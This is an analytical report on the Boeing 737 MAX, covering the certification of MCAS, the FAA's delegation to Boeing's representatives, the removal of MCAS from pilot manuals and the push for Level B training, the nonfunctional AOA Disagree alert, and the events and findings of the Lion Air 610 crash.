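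The description was accurate but incomplete. MCAS was an addition to the Speed Trim System, and at that time it was still the weaker, high-speed version. Even after the accidents, the Special Committee called MCAS an extension of a system that had flown safely for 200 million hours. But the 737 NG's system moved the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, while MCAS moved it to change how the control column felt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a new use of the stabilizer that the regulations had not anticipated. It believed FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have required an issue paper, a document in which the agency and the manufacturer work out how to treat an unusual feature. The FAA cannot delegate that work. The reviewers thought the analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

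The email shows why Boeing employees preferred the description, but not how much the wording influenced the FAA. The paperwork would have made MCAS hard to understand under any name. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the 737 NG, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing gave the FAA a summary of its hazard ratings but kept the detailed analysis and some of the important assumptions in internal specification sheets. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents would not have made the agency's technical staff aware of MCAS's inputs or the limits of its authority. The redesigned function relied on a single vane and could move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

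The US Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA, compiled a timeline of the certification. The aviation news service AIN (2020) reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign. Key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the auditors that they did not. Boeing sent the FAA its formal risk assessments for MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, shortly before the certificate was due. FAA managers said that such timing was not unusual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the hazard information arrived much too late for the FAA to influence the design.

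The FAA had some direct knowledge of MCAS, because its pilots flew the aircraft with and without it working. The regulations did not require them to test combinations of mechanical failure and human error. FAA and Boeing staff agreed that a malfunction would look to pilots like an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but the colleagues who needed that information did not receive it.

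Accounts of who finally approved MCAS are confusing. The Special Committee writes that the FAA kept approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, "through the end of certification process," but then writes in the next sentence that the agency delegated the task after several years of review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review supports the second statement, reporting that the FAA first kept the safety documents for MCAS and later delegated them.

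Handing over work as confidence grows makes sense when a design changes little. But Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, after four years of work with the FAA, without updating the certification plans. Any confidence the certification engineers had in MCAS must have come largely from the earlier version. A second audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, published in February 2021, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

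The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is open to doubt because the FAA accepted Boeing's view of how pilots would respond, and the assumption that they would react within four seconds came from the agency's own guidance. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their experts in Boeing's favor, as they did over lightning protection on the 787. Still, an engineer who saw the single vane and the 2.5-degree limit in one document would have had an obvious reason to question the design. The way Boeing presented the information made such questions much less likely.

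### Pressure on the representatives, and what they kept inside Boeing

In 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

The committee's executive summary gives the survey results as percentages, without the number of people who answered. Representatives with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were afraid. The survey also covered Boeing's representatives in general, so it cannot show how many of those who worked on MCAS felt pressure, or whether anyone gave in to it.

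Other evidence also suggests that Boeing staff who approved work on the FAA's behalf faced undue pressure. The FAA's oversight office interviewed these representatives, made a formal finding about undue pressure and required Boeing to correct the problem. Fierce Electronics reported that Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases, both of which included allegations of pressure on or interference with representatives. In 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the structure of Boeing's delegated organization did not ensure its members were independent enough. The problem continued after the MAX was certified. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, the office's 2024 report, has a section on the FAA's continuing difficulty in addressing allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's aircraft manufacturing.

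The House committee documented four cases on the MAX program in which representatives did not pass important information to the FAA:

- In 2013 one representative agreed to the plan to play down MCAS as a new function.
- Four representatives knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure in 2012, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
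- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and about faulty angle-of-attack data. Boeing did not deal with them properly, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.
- Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a cockpit alert that did not work, and did nothing to inform the FAA.

The committee's majority staff wrote this report, and some of its broader language, such as "culture of concealment," is a political judgment as well as a factual one. The four cases are better supported because they draw largely on Boeing's own records. The staff also acknowledge that not all of the cases involved violations of FAA rules.

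Boeing's procedures partly explain why its representatives did not take concerns to the FAA. A representative with a question or difficulty had to try to resolve it within Boeing's delegated organization before involving the FAA's experts. Representatives could contact the agency directly only to clarify a documented way of showing compliance, and then had to give Boeing a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that these procedures might prevent people from raising concerns freely.

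In the most telling case, in 2016, the representative identified both of the faults that later mattered most, more than two years before the first crash. The representative had the expertise and, unlike a pilot, the time to act. The FAA could have withheld the certificate but did not hear about the concerns. The representative may have considered them settled once Boeing's engineers concluded that no redesign was necessary. Even so, an independent representative is useful mainly in cases like this, where the company is satisfied but the regulator might disagree.

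### Whether delegation was the problem

The Special Committee rejected the common criticism that delegation amounts to "self-certification." It argued that designees add expertise that the FAA could not maintain on its own, because a regulator's engineers can lose touch with the latest technology. Without delegation or far more staff, it said, the agency would fall behind and safety improvements would reach passengers later. Canadian and European regulators delegate too. The committee concluded that the system was effective and warned against dismantling it. It also recommended action on undue pressure and clearer guidance on when representatives and FAA specialists should talk.

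The argument about expertise is good, because the representative who worried about repeated activation and faulty data understood MCAS better than most people at the FAA. The committee's argument from the safety record is weaker. The committee reports that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. With about a billion passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 means about six deaths. Both crashes happened within the 2019 fiscal year, which ran from October 2018 to September 2019, but the figure excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia because they were flying on foreign airlines. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the FAA certifies aircraft for the rest of the world.

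The committee's task was also limited, and it did not examine the technical design or the assumptions behind it. It describes its approach as collaborative rather than investigatory, and its account of the MAX relies mostly on briefings from the FAA and Boeing. The account is therefore more useful for understanding how the certification system should work than for learning what happened to MCAS.

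In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too many certification tasks to industry, and 34 percent cited fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report safety issues. The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety," provided that the FAA is adequately engaged. It found that on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's work independently. The reviewers also noted that the FAA had let Boeing's representatives accept about 40 percent of the certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show compliance, from the start. Delegating the acceptance of these plans did not seem to be common elsewhere.

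This middle position fits the evidence best. Some of the failures had little to do with delegation, such as the poor communication between the FAA's own flight-test staff and engineers, and a ban on delegation would not have improved Boeing's scattered documents. But the proviso about adequate engagement was hard to meet. An office with 24 engineers could not closely follow the work of a thousand engineering representatives, so it depended on them, and on Boeing, to point out what deserved attention. That dependence grew as the FAA delegated more, while Boeing's procedures and the pressure on its staff made it harder to speak up.

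### Compliance and safety

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with the regulations. The Special Committee and the DOT Office of Inspector General also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months as proof that the regulatory system itself was "fundamentally flawed."

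The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that regulations cannot cover every way in which complex systems may interact, so an aircraft can meet all of them and still be unsafe. It adds that some Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them. In terms of the tracking condition, the certification process responded more reliably to the wording of the rules than to the reasons for them.

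Whether the aircraft complied in every respect is also less certain than Boeing and the FAA suggest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that Boeing was entitled to apply for an amended certificate, but could not determine how the autopilot met one current rule. It found the MCAS documents too fragmented to show easily whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

It also questioned a calculation in the safety assessment. Boeing had rated an MCAS failure during a high-speed turn as hazardous, with a limit of once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight envelope at all:

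*P*(failure) × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000, so *P*(failure) ≤ 1/10,000

This method allowed the failure itself to occur as often as once in 10,000 hours. The major rating for ordinary flight already set a stricter limit of once in 100,000 hours, so the hazardous rating added no requirement for the vane or the software. The reviewers said the method was not standard industry practice. In their view, the 1-in-1,000 figure from FAA guidance was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating whether a system is reliable enough.

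A review of the whole aircraft might have shown that a function now relied on a vane that could fail. Boeing's certification plan required the company to send the FAA an aircraft-level hazard assessment, but not the aircraft safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was told that the authorities had agreed to leave that document out. The only record it found of this agreement was the FAA's acceptance of the plan.

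## What pilots and airlines were told: manuals, training and a missing alert

The FAA had to decide whether the 737 MAX met the design rules and how much training pilots would need to fly it, and different people made the two decisions. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which had its own staff and managers, set the minimum training for pilots at US airlines who were moving from the 737 NG to the MAX. Boeing split its work in the same way, with one team dealing with the FAA on airworthiness and a team of technical pilots giving the evaluation group the information it needed about training. These details come from a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true in January 2021, in an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that deferred the company's prosecution for fraud.

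### Removing MCAS from the manual

The FAA approves an aircraft's flight manual, which contains its operating limits and essential procedures. Pilots learn how the systems work mainly from a longer book, the Flight Crew Operations Manual, which Boeing writes. The evaluation group influenced that book through the report it published on each new aircraft, because Boeing had to include certain information from the report in the manuals and training materials for US airlines.

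On March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS. A few hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the operations manual and training documents. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope," a description the redesign had made untrue.

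Forkner may not have known about the redesign, although the timing looks suspicious. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence either way. Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, who ran the MAX program, thought somebody should have told him but were not certain anybody had. Leverkuhn said he had not known about the request to the FAA, and Teal said he did not recall it.

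It is also unclear how quickly the FAA agreed. AirInsight quotes a passage from the committee's report suggesting that the FAA approved the removal within hours, but the report's fuller account says only that the agency "ultimately" permitted it. By November 2016, Forkner was describing the removal as already agreed.

The evaluation group had outdated information about MCAS. In June 2015 Forkner and other Boeing employees had told it that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed turn, which was correct at the time. The redesign lowered the minimum activation speed from about Mach 0.6 to Mach 0.2 (60 to 20 percent of the speed of sound), so MCAS could activate at the speeds at which airliners take off and land. Boeing told some of the FAA's airworthiness staff about this change but not the evaluation group. In August 2016 the group provisionally decided that pilots would not need simulator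 training. Forkner acknowledged in an email that the decision assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane."

On November 15, 2016, Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when he noticed MCAS operating at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them, and that they would have to update the description of the speed trim function in "vol 2," presumably the second volume of the operations manual. A senior engineer confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could activate outside high-speed turns.

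Two days after the simulator session, the evaluation group sent Boeing a draft of its report. Boeing returned it with a note from Forkner proposing to delete a reference to MCAS, "since it's outside normal operating envelope." He repeated the request in January 2017. The group published the report that July without mentioning MCAS, and the manuals and training materials for US airlines left it out too.

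The Department of Justice's agreement calls the pilot "Boeing Employee-1." *Victims' Families' Proffer of Facts* (2022), a court filing by Naoise Connolly Ryan and other relatives of crash victims, identifies him as Forkner. In the agreement, Boeing admitted that he and his colleague intentionally concealed the change to protect the training decision. The admission binds Boeing but not Forkner, whom a jury acquitted of fraud in 2022.

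The November messages suggest that Forkner sent his March request in good faith, relying on old information. That does not explain his later requests, because by then he knew that MCAS operated at low speed. The messages also show that the redesign had gone unreported inside Boeing for more than seven months. The technical pilots were responsible for telling the evaluation group about changes to the flight controls, and one of them learned of this change by chance.

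### Whether pilots needed to know

Boeing thought pilots could handle a false activation of MCAS without knowing that it existed, because the runaway-stabilizer procedure was the same whatever the cause. This reasoning had some merit, since an airliner contains far more software than any crew could study, and in an emergency pilots need to know what to do more than why it works. The procedure would also stop MCAS if a crew used it early enough.

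But the crew first had to recognize the problem as a runaway stabilizer, and MCAS paused between movements. A pilot expecting continuous movement could easily conclude during a pause that the problem was over. The turning trim wheel was also a weak clue, because the older speed trim function turns it during normal flight. A pilot who had read about MCAS would at least have had an explanation for a stabilizer that kept moving nose-down after he corrected it.

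Boeing's "hazardous" rating for a runaway in the high-speed turn also assumed "pilot training to recognize the runaway." Pilots of the 737 trained for runaways in general, so Boeing could say it had met this condition, but nobody had shown that this training would help pilots recognize this particular kind.

Forkner's argument that MCAS worked far outside normal flight held only when its sensor was working. A pilot might fly an entire career without needing MCAS, but after the redesign a broken vane could activate it during an ordinary climb. Crews need manuals largely for handling failures, so the fact that pilots would rarely need MCAS was a poor reason to leave it out.

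At least one airline had heard of MCAS. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation on crew training. Two slides described MCAS as a function that moved the stabilizer nose-down on its own near a stall and was not active in normal operation. According to the House committee, Southwest's pilots did not receive this information, and Boeing later had references to MCAS removed from documents it gave to airlines, including Southwest. The slides described an earlier, weaker version, so they would have misled pilots about what MCAS could do by 2017. Dan Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress in June 2019 that Boeing's silence toward pilots was a "huge error of omission."

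### Why Boeing wanted Level B training

The FAA grades the training for a new version of an aircraft from A to E, according to how much it differs from the old one:

| Level | Typical training |
|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a revised page of the manual |
| B | A computer course, video or lecture |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems |
| D | Practice of flight maneuvers, generally in a full-flight simulator |
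| E | Training in an advanced simulator or the aircraft itself |

Pilots could complete Level B training on a tablet anywhere in the world. For Level D, they had to travel to a simulator that cost millions of dollars, and they couldn't fly for their airline while they trained. Level B was a strong selling point against Airbus's A320neo because an airline that already flew the 737 NG could add the MAX without sending its pilots back to a simulator.

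Teal described Level B as a "design objective." The program aimed for no more than 16 hours of Level B training, and the course that the FAA eventually approved took about two. Boeing began promising Level B training long before the FAA had decided what to require. In March 2014, it showed Ethiopian Airlines a slide stating that training would be "limited to Level B," with a small note that certification was still pending. In a press release that July, it said without qualification that NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

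Leverkuhn and Teal told the committee's staff that their purpose was safety rather than cost. Leverkuhn gave the example of a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit. The two should look and handle alike so that he does not have to keep track of which one he is flying. This is a good argument for making the aircraft similar, but it does not justify limiting training on the remaining differences. Pilots also could not prepare for a difference that Boeing had removed from the manual.

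The House committee found that the goal also discouraged Boeing from adding some safety features, including synthetic airspeed, an independent estimate of speed that can help reveal a faulty sensor. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague discussed checklists for another new system, which relied on pilots' skill with trim. Forkner proposed presenting the skill to others as basic and intuitive. The colleague feared that younger pilots used to automation no longer found it so. Forkner replied that this was "probably true, but it's the box we're painted into" by Level B.

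FAA staff did resist Boeing's plan for Level B training. In May 2015 an official in the agency's evaluation group wrote in an email that it would probably be insufficient. According to an attached memo, six new systems might require more training, and one of them would need a full-flight simulator. MCAS, which Boeing had presented as part of the speed trim function, was not among the six.

The memo shows that the group was willing to challenge Boeing over systems it knew about. But the group eventually accepted Level B for all six, satisfied that Boeing had dealt with its concerns. So an accurate description of MCAS might not have led to simulator training. It would more likely have kept MCAS in the manual, because the group had agreed to its removal on the understanding that MCAS operated only in high-speed turns.

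### The Southwest contract

In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest, the first US customer for the MAX, that put a price on failure. According to *Victims' Families' Proffer of Facts*, Boeing would reduce the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on another 191. The minimum cost to Boeing would therefore have been:

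- 200 × $1 million = $200 million for the firm orders
- 391 × $1 million = $391 million if Southwest used all its options

The possible payment to this one customer was between 7 and 13 percent of the estimated $3 billion cost of re-engining the 737.

Southwest described slightly different terms in a 2019 letter to the House committee. Boeing would owe $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not fly the NG and MAX interchangeably "due to any reason." It would also have to reimburse certain training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required longer training or a simulator. Under this wording, a single simulator session would not necessarily have triggered the $1 million payment, since pilots could presumably have flown both versions after completing it. The committee nevertheless assumed that it would when calculating Boeing's exposure.

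The contract shows how much Level B was worth to Boeing, but not that it influenced particular employees. Leverkuhn and Teal said they were largely unaware of it and did not think Forkner had helped negotiate it. Forkner wrote in December 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars," much less than the contract implied. He clearly felt under pressure, whether or not he knew the Southwest terms. In September 2016, a month after the FAA's provisional decision, Boeing gave his team an award for helping develop the Level B training.

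### What airlines could decide for themselves

Level B was the FAA's minimum, and US airlines could train their pilots more thoroughly. Airlines and regulators in other countries could set their own standards, and several airlines there asked Boeing about training beyond Level B.

In March 2017 a Boeing sales director for Africa and the Caribbean passed on a customer's question about the cost of training crews. Forkner replied that there would be no simulator training for pilots moving from the NG to the MAX. "Boeing will not allow that to happen," he wrote, adding that the company would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it.

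In June 2017 Forkner told another airline, which was considering simulator sessions, that there was "absolutely no reason" for them. He wrote that once the engines were running, the only procedural difference was that the landing gear handle no longer had an "off" position. He said that Boeing could not see what pilots would gain from a three-hour session and warned that requiring one would burden the airline's operations. The airline gave way. Boeing removed the airline's name from the emails it gave Congress, but it was probably Lion Air. On the day the exchange began, Forkner complained to a colleague that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX, perhaps "because of their own stupidity."

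That December Forkner told a colleague that he had made a foreign airline "feel stupid" for wanting extra training, and that such calls saved Boeing a lot of money. Leverkuhn and Teal, neither of whom was Forkner's supervisor, said they had not known about these conversations. In January 2020 Boeing apologized for the messages. That same month it reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

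The airlines that asked for more training could not easily insist on it. Boeing had designed the aircraft and knew far more about it than they did, and the FAA had already accepted a computer course. An airline that disagreed would have had to pay for training that its competitors did without.

Airlines with large 737 fleets also had good reasons to welcome Level B. In January 2020 Southwest had three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American had one for 4,200. A simulator running 18 hours a day, with two pilots in each three-hour session, could train 12 pilots a day. At that rate, American would have needed 350 days to train everyone and Southwest about 280, with no simulator time left for other training. Simulators were even scarcer when the MAX entered service. Boeing's supplier announced its first delivery of a MAX simulator in November 2017, months after the airline in the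 June exchange had asked. Southwest had also helped create the pressure on Boeing to avoid simulator training by bargaining for compensation if its pilots could not move freely between the two versions.

It is hard to know whether a simulator session in 2017 would have prepared pilots for the accidents. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that pilots should have experienced MCAS and its failures in simulation, which would probably have helped a great deal. But the airline in the June exchange was not asking for training on MCAS, and its instructors would have had no reason to rehearse a false activation of a system missing from the manual. An ordinary session might have included a runaway stabilizer, which would have given pilots useful practice with the cutout switches but would not have reproduced the pauses or the other warnings. Removing MCAS from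 the manual therefore also reduced the value of any extra training an airline chose to provide.

### The AOA Disagree alert

The AOA Disagree alert could also have told pilots in flight that a vane had failed. This message appears on the main flight display when the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing made it standard on the 737 NG in 2006 at a customer's request, and the approved design of the MAX included it. But on the MAXs delivered before the first crash, the alert worked only if the airline had bought the optional AOA indicator, a dial showing the angle of attack. Fewer than 20 percent of those aircraft had the dial.

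Boeing later blamed its software supplier, Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace), for linking the alert to the dial. The history in the House committee's report spreads the blame more evenly:

1. In January 2014, a joint review by the two companies produced a Boeing requirement that the alert depend on the dial. Collins later noticed that the detailed requirements were unclear and asked Boeing about them.
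2. In November 2014, Boeing told Collins that the alert should not depend on the dial. Collins delivered software that followed this instruction.
3. In May 2015, Boeing reported a separate fault. When a vane supplied no valid data, the display showed a failure flag, but the disagree alert could appear at the same time. The alert was meaningless in that case, because there was nothing valid to compare.
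4. In July 2015, Collins fixed this by making the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert. On an aircraft without the dial, the alert could no longer appear at all. Boeing tested the change, found that it had cured the reported fault, and accepted it.

Collins wrote the faulty fix, but Boeing had changed the requirement and then failed to notice that the fix contradicted its latest instruction. The test covered the problem Boeing had reported and apparently did not check whether the alert still worked on an aircraft without the dial.

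Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. It concluded in an internal review that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the correction could wait until 2020, when it planned to update the software for a larger version of the aircraft. One of the authorized representatives agreed. In October 2017 an employee who wanted to tell pilots what they might be missing wrote, "I still think we need a bulletin." A colleague suggested a less formal notice to airlines. Boeing prepared the notice but never sent it.

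Deliveries continued, and by the time of the first crash about 200 aircraft had an alert that did not work. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the dial. In August 2018, a year after the discovery, Boeing issued Lion Air an operations manual that still pictured the alert and explained when it would appear. A pilot who trusted the manual could reasonably assume that the vanes agreed if the alert did not appear.

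Boeing and the FAA said the alert was not critical to safety, and the House committee did not dispute this. But the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said in 2019 that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the company had made a mistake. John Hamilton, chief engineer for commercial airplanes, said he was not sure why Boeing had not told customers.

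Boeing could have corrected the alert much sooner. After the first crash, it sent Collins revised requirements on November 14, 2018, and the FAA certified the new software 103 days later, on February 25, 2019. At half that speed, work begun in August 2017 would have led to certified software by about March 2018, more than seven months before Lion Air 610 crashed. Boeing would still have had to install it on aircraft already in service, and companies work faster after an accident. But Boeing could have told airlines about the fault without any new software.

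It is less certain how much the alert would have helped. The faulty vane on the Lion Air aircraft was off by 21 degrees, more than enough to trigger it. Boeing argued that the alert gave only supplementary information and did not call for any particular action. The crews in both accidents already faced several warnings, and one more might have added to the confusion. However, it would have been the only one to indicate a problem with the vanes, while the airspeed and altitude warnings indicated some of the effects. In flight, the alert would have been much more useful to a crew that knew MCAS could move the stabilizer in response to a bad vane reading, but the manual did not mention MCAS.

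The missing alert would probably have been more valuable on the ground than in the air. The Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same faulty vane the day before the accident, and Indonesian investigators found that the missing alert had made it harder for that crew to identify the vane as the source of the problem. If they had seen the message and reported it, the mechanics working on the aircraft that night would have had a specific part to check. This would not have helped Ethiopian Airlines 302, whose vane began giving false readings shortly after takeoff on the accident flight.

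## Lion Air 610 and the decision to keep the aircraft flying

### A replacement sensor with a 21-degree error

The Lion Air aircraft was little more than two months old when its instruments began to fail. On October 26, 2018, on a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado in Indonesia, warning flags replaced the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display. The flags came back on later flights. Mechanics in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and erased the fault messages. In Manado, rain and the risk of lightning kept a mechanic from checking the wiring. The next morning the pilots asked for more work on the problem, and the mechanic suggested that Denpasar might be a better place to do it.

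This history comes from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. Tests after the accident found that the wiring inside the original left angle-of-attack sensor lost contact at temperatures below about 60°C. A mechanic in Denpasar had correctly identified this sensor as the part to replace on October 28. But the replacement was more dangerous because it sent a normal-looking signal that was about 21 degrees too high, and the aircraft's computers accepted it. The old sensor had often sent no usable signal, which the computers recognized as invalid.

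The replacement sensor had come from a 737-900ER belonging to Malindo Air, a Malaysian airline, which removed it in August 2017 because of similar warning flags. Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Miramar, Florida, fitted a new vane, calibrated the sensor and approved it for service that November. Its work order recorded satisfactory test results. KNKT concluded that Xtra had miscalibrated the sensor without noticing. One possible cause was a switch that set the test instrument to measure angles either absolutely or relative to a zero point chosen by the technician. In October 2019 the FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate.

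Lion Air's mechanics had another chance to catch the error when the sensor was installed in Denpasar. Boeing's maintenance manual recommended a test with a special fixture, which Denpasar did not have. The alternative was to hold the vane fully up, centered and fully down, and check the reading on an aircraft computer each time. Done properly, this should have revealed an error as large as 21 degrees. The mechanic said he had done this test but had not written down the readings. He gave investigators photographs as evidence, but one showed the captain's display before the new sensor had arrived, and others showed the computer of a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish that he had performed the test properly.

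According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, 31 pages were also missing from Lion Air's October maintenance logs, and the investigators thought the airline should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults.

### October 28: the flight that landed

The aircraft left Denpasar for Jakarta that evening. The captain's stick shaker started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight, and his airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. The captain compared both displays with the standby instruments, decided that his own was wrong and gave the controls to the first officer.

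MCAS activated after the crew retracted the flaps and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots trimmed the nose up, and MCAS pushed it down again. At about 5,000 feet the aircraft descended and gathered speed, and the control column grew heavier. Near 10,000 feet the crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. They turned it back on at about 17,000 feet, MCAS resumed, and they turned it off again. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

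Bloomberg reported in March 2019, citing people familiar with the investigation, that a third, off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the trim motor. Indonesian investigators confirmed that the pilot was there, but the summary of KNKT's final report credits the flight crew with stopping MCAS. If Bloomberg's account is right, the flight is weak evidence that an ordinary crew could have coped, because the person who recognized the problem did not have to fly the aircraft, read checklists or talk to controllers. The decision to turn the power back on also suggests that nobody in the cockpit understood the cause.

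None of the checklists the crew used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, so they continued to Jakarta. In the maintenance log, the captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a light had warned of a pressure difference in the system that makes the column feel heavier at speed. He left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. He told the airline in a separate electronic report that the speed trim system had run in the wrong direction, but neither the mechanics nor the next crew received that information.

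The mechanic in Jakarta worked on the problems recorded in the log. He flushed the left-hand air pressure sensors, cleaned an electrical connector and ran tests, which the aircraft passed. He released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. KNKT found that only the maintenance procedure for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors would have fixed the fault. The alert that should have led him to that procedure did not work on this aircraft.

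Bellamy (2019) notes that KNKT criticized Lion Air's record-keeping and reporting even though nobody had told its pilots about MCAS. Not knowing about MCAS fairly excuses the crew for failing to identify the cause, but not for leaving two facts out of the log. The stick shaker had run for the entire flight, which is a serious fault whatever the cause, and the crew had switched off part of the flight controls to get home. Anyone who read both facts would have had good reason to ground the aircraft.

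### October 29: the flight that crashed

The captain, aged 31, had the flu. The airline had called the first officer, aged 41, at 4 a.m. for a flight that was not on his schedule. Each had flown the 737 for more than 4,000 hours. The cockpit voice recorder, which covered their preparations, captured no discussion of the faults in the log.

The times below are local and come from KNKT's account of the two flight recorders.

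| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:20:35 | As the nose wheel leaves the runway, the captain's stick shaker starts. It continues for most of the flight. |
| 6:20:47 | The first officer reports that the airspeed readings disagree. He asks whether the captain wants to return and gets no answer. |
| 6:21:37 | The captain calls for the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer does not respond. |
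| 6:22:04 | The first officer tells controllers that they have a "flight control problem." |
| 6:22:33 | The flaps finish retracting, and MCAS pushes the nose down for about 10 seconds. The aircraft loses about 600 feet. |
| 6:22:41 | The captain orders the flaps out again, which disables MCAS. |
| 6:25:13 | The flaps start to retract again. The recorder captures no discussion of this. |
| 6:25:17 | The first officer finds the checklist for unreliable airspeed, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the captain first asked for those steps. |
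| 6:25:27 to 6:30:42 | MCAS activates 21 times. The crew trims the nose back up each time. |
| 6:30:48 | The captain asks the first officer to take over. |
| 6:31:00 | MCAS activates for 8 seconds. The first officer trims back for 1 second. |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS activates for another 8 seconds. The first officer is pulling on the column with 82 pounds of force. |
| 6:31:33 | The first officer says that the aircraft is flying down. When he repeats it, the captain, who is talking to controllers, replies, "it's ok." |
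| 6:31:46 | The aircraft is descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 6:31:54 | The flight data recording ends. |

When the captain lowered the flaps, MCAS stopped for more than two minutes. He had no way of knowing that the flaps mattered, because the manual did not mention MCAS. MCAS restarted when the flaps came up again.

For the next five minutes the captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. The times in KNKT's account add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS in this period and about 120 seconds of nose-up trim by the crew, mainly the captain, who reversed almost all of each MCAS movement. The first officer trimmed up for 13 seconds in all, against 24 seconds of nose-down movement, and reversed only a small part of each movement. In less than 50 seconds the stabilizer went from 5.4 to 0.3 on the cockpit's trim scale, where a lower number means further nose-down.

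In KNKT's timeline of the handover, the captain does not explain how much he had been trimming. He may not have realized it, since pilots trim partly by habit to relieve the force on the column. The first officer had spent most of the flight searching for a checklist, reading it aloud and answering the radio. Controllers knew that the flight had a control problem but had not received a distress call, and they gave it nine heading instructions in under eight minutes.

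This crew also sought help from a third person, an engineer traveling as a passenger. At 6:28 the captain asked a flight attendant to fetch him. He apparently reached the cockpit, because half a minute later the captain asked somebody to "look what happened." But the engineer had told the pilots before takeoff that he was not qualified on the MAX.

### What the Indonesian investigators concluded

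KNKT listed nine contributing factors:

1. During design and certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to failures in ways that proved wrong, although the assumptions were consistent with industry guidance.
2. Because of these assumptions and an incomplete review of the many effects in the cockpit, Boeing considered a single sensor acceptable.
3. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which made it vulnerable to false data.
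4. Manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS and too little on using trim.
5. The AOA Disagree alert did not work, so the previous crew could not report it and mechanics could not use it to find the fault.
6. Xtra miscalibrated the replacement sensor and did not detect the error.
7. Investigators could not establish that the mechanic in Denpasar had tested the sensor properly, and the error went unnoticed.
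8. The October 28 crew did not record the stick shaker or their use of the runaway-stabilizer procedure.
9. The accident crew could not manage the alerts, the MCAS activations and the radio calls together. The situation was difficult, and the pilots had weaknesses in manual flying, checklists and communication that instructors had already noticed in training.

According to the training records, instructors had noted that the first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand and had once failed to identify the right emergency checklist. They had told the captain to improve his teamwork. But the captain had passed all his checks, and the first officer's most recent ones had been satisfactory, so the airline considered both pilots fit to fly.

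Euronews (2019) summed up the findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. KNKT did not rank the factors, and it warns that its reports are not meant to assign blame.

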